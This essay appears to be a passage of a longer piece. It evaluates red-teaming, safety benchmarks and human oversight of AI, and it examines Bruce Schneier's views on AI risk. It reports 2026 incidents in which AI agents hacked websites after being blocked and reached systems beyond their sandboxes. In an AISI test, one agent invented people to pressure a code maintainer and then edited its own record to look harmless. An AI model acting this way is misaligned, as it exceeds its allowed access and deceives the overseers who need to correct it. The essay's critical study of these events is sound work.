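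Requiring forty times the effort from attackers stops only those who would have managed the old amount but not the new one. Nobody knows how many of those there are, so risk can't be assumed to fall by the same factor. The institute also warns that getting a model to comply may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes red-teaming in general because exercises end once harmful content appears, so they don't measure how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it.

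Safeguards also differ greatly between companies. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the estimated cost of reliably getting past a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. Two models withstood every attack, though FAR.AI says this does not certify them as secure. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so strong safeguards on one product reduce the risk from that product but may do less for the public while similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are available.

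Defenders of red-teaming point to the fixes it produces. The AI Security Institute says that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that its work with developers has led to fixes. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the practice. It responds with case studies and argues that red teams imitate real attacks on whole products, which benchmarks for a model alone cannot do.

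Red-teaming is better for finding problems than for proving that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attacks they run and what tools the model can use, and that a team may miss whole classes of risk. The flaws a red team finds are real, but a team that finds none may have looked in the wrong places. Its result may also not hold for the next version of the model. Schneier likewise argued in August 2026 that even a successful test of clothing meant to confuse facial recognition gives no reason to trust it against new software.

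### Safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark scores models on a fixed set of questions or tasks, so it is easy to repeat and advertise. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned that companies could present gains in general ability as gains in safety. The researchers combined a dozen ability tests into one score per model and checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks.

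Safety test scores often correlated with the capability score. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's conversation matches human preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with that score. Ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench behaved like one more ability test. It is a fairly easy example to criticize, since many people would not call it a safety test.

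Users can still be safer when scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability. If a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, that risk has fallen. The complaint is that a company could credit the improvement to investment in safety when it was only building larger models, much as a hospital might credit its bracelets with a fall in abductions that its education program had caused. Ren and colleagues add that a more capable model could do more harm if misused, which a rising score on such a benchmark would not reveal.

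Later research supports much of this criticism. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' rankings on several kinds of safety benchmark, including ethics and bias, were more closely related to their rankings on ability tests than to one another.

One example is BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must identify who is strong. The correct answer is that the question cannot be answered. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning can raise the score without any change in bias.

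*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a different problem with R-Judge, in which models label records of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

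Which model looks safest can also depend on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that, of 18 models from 2024 and 2025, Llama-3.1-8B did best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but was worst at recognizing harmless records in R-Judge. The AgentHarm score they used does not separate models that refuse a task from models that try and fail, so a weak model can look safe. A buyer who saw only one of these scores could easily choose the wrong model.

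Researchers who criticize these benchmarks mostly want to improve them. Desai and colleagues say that weak agreement between safety tests may only mean that safety has several parts. They also found that tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) do measure something distinct from ability. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated fairly well with a separate test of harmful compliance, at 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, though the estimate is imprecise.

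*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluation, says that a benchmark may detect the effect of a particular change even if it measures a broad ability poorly. It also cautions policymakers against treating benchmark results alone as assurance of safety. One reason for caution is that 143 of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) test only a single exchange with the model, while real use often involves many. A benchmark can help developers reduce a specific risk, but a single safety score for a whole product is more likely to affect how safe buyers feel than how safe the product is.

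### Human oversight

Laws often require a person to supervise an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

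Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty systems.

Experiments give this charge some support. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to about 45%.

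*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human reviewers will catch fewer errors than lawmakers expect in the tasks where AI outperforms people.

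Supporters of the Act can reply that the Act calls for effective oversight, which a reviewer who approves everything does not provide. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Oversight can also be valuable apart from accuracy, because it gives people someone to appeal to and hold responsible.

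Those benefits are real, but they don't show that a reviewer makes the system's decisions safer. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to produce evidence that people can oversee it. Under such a rule, an agency could not count a human reviewer as a safeguard until it had tested whether the reviewer catches the algorithm's mistakes.

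## Schneier's own judgements of AI risk

Schneier has been judging AI risk in public since at least 2018, so some of his judgements can now be compared with later events. In these writings he does not explicitly apply the terms of his 2008 essay to AI, so connecting the two is an inference, though the ideas match closely in places.

### The extinction statement

In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, Schneier wrote that he saw fear of AI "more as a mirror of our own society" than as a sign of what was coming. He argued that most of the security risks of driverless cars already existed in internet-connected cars with drivers, and that most of the risks of robot soldiers already existed in autonomous weapons. On this view, AI makes familiar dangers worse but adds few new ones.

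In May 2023 Schneier signed a one-sentence statement, coordinated by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, and admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction". He also resolved to stop signing group statements.

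At least one expert, Schneier, therefore meant less by signing than the headlines implied. He agreed with three other writers that most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off, but his retraction is not evidence of how many of them read the sentence as he did. The retraction was also not very reassuring, because a risk similar to nuclear war is large, and he thought that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar."

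### Doomsayers, reformers and warriors

That October, in *AI Risks*, an essay on Schneier's blog, he and Nathan Sanders, who often writes with him about AI and democracy, divided the people arguing about AI into three camps. The doomsayers fear that AI will kill or enslave everyone. The reformers care about harms already happening, such as racist policing and low-paid work labeling disturbing material. The warriors talk about terrorists and competition with China, some out of real concern and others for money.

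Schneier and Sanders's analysis of agendas is strongest on the group they call the warriors. They point out that the regulations large AI companies were asking for would be expensive to comply with, and so would probably protect those companies from start-ups. A reader who knows this has a good reason to check whether a proposed rule reduces any risk.

Schneier and Sanders's analysis of the doomsayers is weaker. They mention Elon Musk's reported views on who should have children and the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's interest in the cause, neither of which affects the probability of a catastrophe. A reader called Medo complained in the comments that this discredited concern about AI catastrophe by association. Medo added that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years, so worrying about such AI no longer required caring about the distant future.

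Schneier has commitments too. He has long wanted to limit corporate power, and the 2023 essay ends by recommending such limits, along with a publicly run AI project. His commitments don't make him wrong, just as Musk's opinions don't make the doomsayers wrong.

The two writers also worried that talk of extinction would distract people from more immediate harms. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi later found no such effect on the public's concerns.

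### Mistaking a service for a friend

Schneier's December 2023 essay *AI and Trust* comes closest to his older distinction. He separated the trust people place in a friend, whose character they know, from the trust they place in a bank or an airline, which rests on laws and professional rules. He expected people to confuse the two with chatbots. A chatbot talks like a friend, but it is a service run by a company, which may use the user's trust for profit.

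In Schneier's 2008 terms, this is a false sense of security. The user feels secure because of the conversation, but their actual security depends on who controls the system and what the law requires of them. This claim is also easier to check than one about extinction, because investigators can find out what a company does with its users' data. Schneier proposed regulating the companies so that they would deserve users' trust.

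In 2025 Schneier surprised some readers by endorsing Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He called it a sober book about "the very real risks of AI" and said both skeptics and believers needed to understand its arguments, but he did not say in the endorsement that they were correct. The endorsement is compatible with his 2023 position, though anyone who saw only his name on the book could easily have misread it, as people had misread his signature.

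### Power and genies

Much of Schneier's 2026 writing concerns who controls AI. In one essay, he asked who should decide whether a model such as Claude Mythos is too dangerous to release. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) argued that AI can support or diminish people's agency, depending partly on the technology but mostly on the economic system around it.

His other main subject was genie behavior, his name for an AI completing a task in a way its user did not want or intend. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he wished for and then could not eat. In a recent example from *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), a user asked an agent for a place in a full gym class, and the agent worked out how to cancel other people's reservations. Schneier and Raghavan argue that nobody can list every restriction on a request in advance, but that people manage because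 they share enough context to guess what others mean.

Schneier and his co-authors propose measuring the problem with a "genie coefficient", meaning how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. This could supply figures the debate lacks on how often lesser failures happen, since these are common enough to count. But an agent that follows its user's wishes 9,999 times and then deletes a company's database and backups would have a very low average drift, so a useful measure would have to record the severity of failures as well as their frequency. Someone would also have to judge what each user had meant.

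### The headlines about rogue agents

In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (September 30, 2026), Schneier complained about press coverage of OpenAI's agents, comparing two sets of headlines with a report by the research organization Transluce. The New York Times had written that OpenAI's systems "meddled" with US government sites after "going rogue", and other outlets had reported that an agent hacked Australia's health service. Schneier concluded that there had been "no actual hacking" in the American cases and stressed that the file an agent fetched in Australia was public.

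The Transluce report supports part of this. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied public records from a web address scanning service that agents had used to get around restrictions. They found three attempts to hack providers of public data. They called the activity minor and saw no evidence that any attempt had worked.

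But they did call these hacking attempts, and they warned that their incomplete records could not rule out successes elsewhere. The agents had been doing ordinary research and began looking for security flaws when a site blocked them. Transluce considered this the important finding because it showed that an agent may turn to hacking even when its task is unrelated to hacking.

Schneier also matched the headlines with the wrong incidents. For the US Department of Education, he quoted Transluce's account of a university library in New Mexico. The department's case was in a second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), published the same day as his post. In it, Cable, Chiu and colleagues describe more than 200,000 requests to a department website, including a crude attempt to insert a database command through a web address. The attempt failed, and the department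 noticed no effect on its services. Schneier said he did not know where two other American anecdotes came from. One likely source is OpenAI's own disclosure, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

His mistake about Australia matters more. The file he described came from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the headlines were about a different website, the Medicare statistics portal. Transluce may have added to the confusion by saying that the government's announcement probably overlapped with its findings. Still, the facts were available. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held six days before Schneier's post, an agent had gained unauthorized access to the portal, reached non-public files and written files to the server. OpenAI had apologized by September 29, according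 to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

Later documents confirmed that this was hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told the agency running the portal that a model had found a way "to make the server carry out instructions" without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

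| Website (2026) | What the agents did | Result | In Schneier's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico library, May | sent seven probes for security flaws and a burst of 80 requests | apparently failed | quoted at length |
| US Department of Education, June | made over 200,000 requests, including an attempted database attack | failed | mentioned only in a quotation from the Times |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, June | tested whether the site would run outside code, then fetched a blocked file from another server | probe failed, public file obtained | quoted at length |
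| Medicare statistics portal, June | made the server carry out instructions | read non-public files and wrote a test file | treated as the institute's case |

Schneier's own definition of hacking also weakens his view. In a talk that August, he had defined a hack as something a system permits but its designers did not anticipate or want. Getting a blocked file from a server meant for testing fits that definition well, even if the file is public.

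Schneier was right that "meddled" suggests interference nobody had found, and that "going rogue" draws attention away from the company that ran the agents. He also said that AI systems do sometimes attack networks on their own. But he was wrong to judge the incidents almost entirely by the damage. A burglar who tries a locked door and leaves has stolen nothing, but the homeowner has learned something about the risk of burglary. Similarly, an agent's failed attempts are weak evidence of harm but much better evidence of what it will do when something blocks it.

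### The AI Security Institute's test

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a harder test of Schneier's idea of genie behavior. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations on the internet, 19 in total. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) says that nobody was harmed.

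Claude Mythos 5 accounted for most of the runs with unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. Only one of the other 79 runs, or about 1%, included any. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, so neither figure is a base rate for ordinary use.

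In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) read the agents' instructions and concluded that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes in them. The legal news service Out-Law supports this reading, reporting that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

The institute's later research makes loopholes a less complete explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

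Schneier argues that AIs behave like genies because they lack the context people share. An AI thinks outside the box, he says, because it "has no concept of the box." A model that can report that its action would hurt someone seems to have at least part of that concept. The genie comparison still fits, since some genies in stories understand the wish and spoil it anyway, though the remedy changes. More careful instructions help an agent that has misunderstood its user, but they may do little for one that can recognize a limit and still ignores it.

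### The possible and the probable

In a 2010 essay, *Worst-Case Thinking*, Schneier criticized people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain, instead of considering how likely it is. They also overlook the other side of the trade-off, which usually has a worst case too. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but a country that refuses to build one might run short of electricity.

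This is a good objection to the argument that any precaution against AI is justified because extinction is possible. The usual reply is that very high stakes can justify acting on a low probability. If a precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L*, it pays for itself when the probability of the loss is above *C*/(*rL*). For the burglar alarm, that threshold was $100/(0.5 × $5,000), or 4%. If the possible loss were $5 million, the same alarm would be worth buying at any risk above 0.004%.

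The reply is correct as arithmetic, but hardly anyone can tell a risk of 0.004% from one of 0.0004%, and that tenfold error reverses the decision. If the imagined loss is large enough, the formula would justify almost any precaution, including two that contradict each other. Schneier's warning is therefore most useful when the probability is tiny and nobody has a sound way to estimate it.

Most people who worry about AI catastrophe do not claim that the risk is tiny. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put it at 5%, and Yudkowsky and Soares put it far higher. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but they are claims about probability, and a critic has to show that they are too high. Schneier also accepts the reply in practice, since he wanted AI to get as much effort as future pandemics without first establishing how likely an AI catastrophe was.

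### Will there be a warning?

Schneier took his main reason for calm from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks argued that before anyone builds truly dangerous machines, people will build somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent ones, and before those, merely annoying ones. Schneier quoted this argument in 2018 and in June 2023. That October, he and Sanders concluded that the dangers would not be sudden and that "we will have time to change course."

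The 2026 incidents bear out the first part. AI agents, examples of Brooks's lesser machines, deleted data, cheated on tests and broke into websites without causing a catastrophe. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and some joined in after coming across an unsanctioned message board, according to an investigation by METR (2026).

People often found them late. The Medicare breach took place on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of runs, and emailed the Australian agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach. Information Age reports that the email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next day. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete would have grown by about 70% in those 83 days.

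Anthropic took longer to discover one incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. One happened in January but came to light only in August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.

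Schneier gives a reason to doubt that people will see harms from AI coming. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) compares people who tell an AI to hack a system with an AI that does so on its own, and calls the second worse "because we might never know it happened." For years, Volkswagen's engineers hid software that cheated on emissions tests, and an AI might invent the same trick without telling anyone.

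This is hard to reconcile with Brooks's argument. It also conflicts with Schneier's post of September 30, in which he said he was "much more worried" about human hackers using AI than about AI acting by itself. He may have meant that human hackers are the bigger problem today and that autonomous hacking, especially of things like tax codes, will be the bigger one later, but he doesn't say so.

A warning is also useful only if people recognize it. Schneier had expected lesser machines to reveal the danger in advance, but when some appeared, he spent most of his post arguing that the press had exaggerated them. People may dismiss small incidents, and a larger one may come too late to serve as a warning.

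So far, people have fixed particular weaknesses faster than they have agreed on broader changes. The AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Australia set up a task force and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. But The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) found no consensus among companies or regulators on whether to slow down, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for it. In the United States, technology executives adopted a voluntary code, and the Trump administration opposed binding rules that could hinder innovation.

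Cryptography, Schneier's original field, is a more encouraging case. On November 30, amid rumors that an AI had made a breakthrough in breaking codes, Schneier stressed in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that a result can astonish specialists without exposing anyone's messages. He added that cryptographers assume such breakthroughs when they design algorithms. But he thought the newest algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were easier targets than older ones such as RSA because researchers have studied them for less time.

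Schneier also quoted an essay he wrote in 2018, when people feared that quantum computers would break public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. He argued that losing public-key cryptography would be a huge blow but that people could adapt. For example, two people could get pieces of a shared key from several different servers, or register in person at the store where they buy their phones. He describes no comparable fallback for AI agents that ignore their limits. In his September 30 post, he wrote only that people still need to figure out how to make AI systems respect unstated restrictions.
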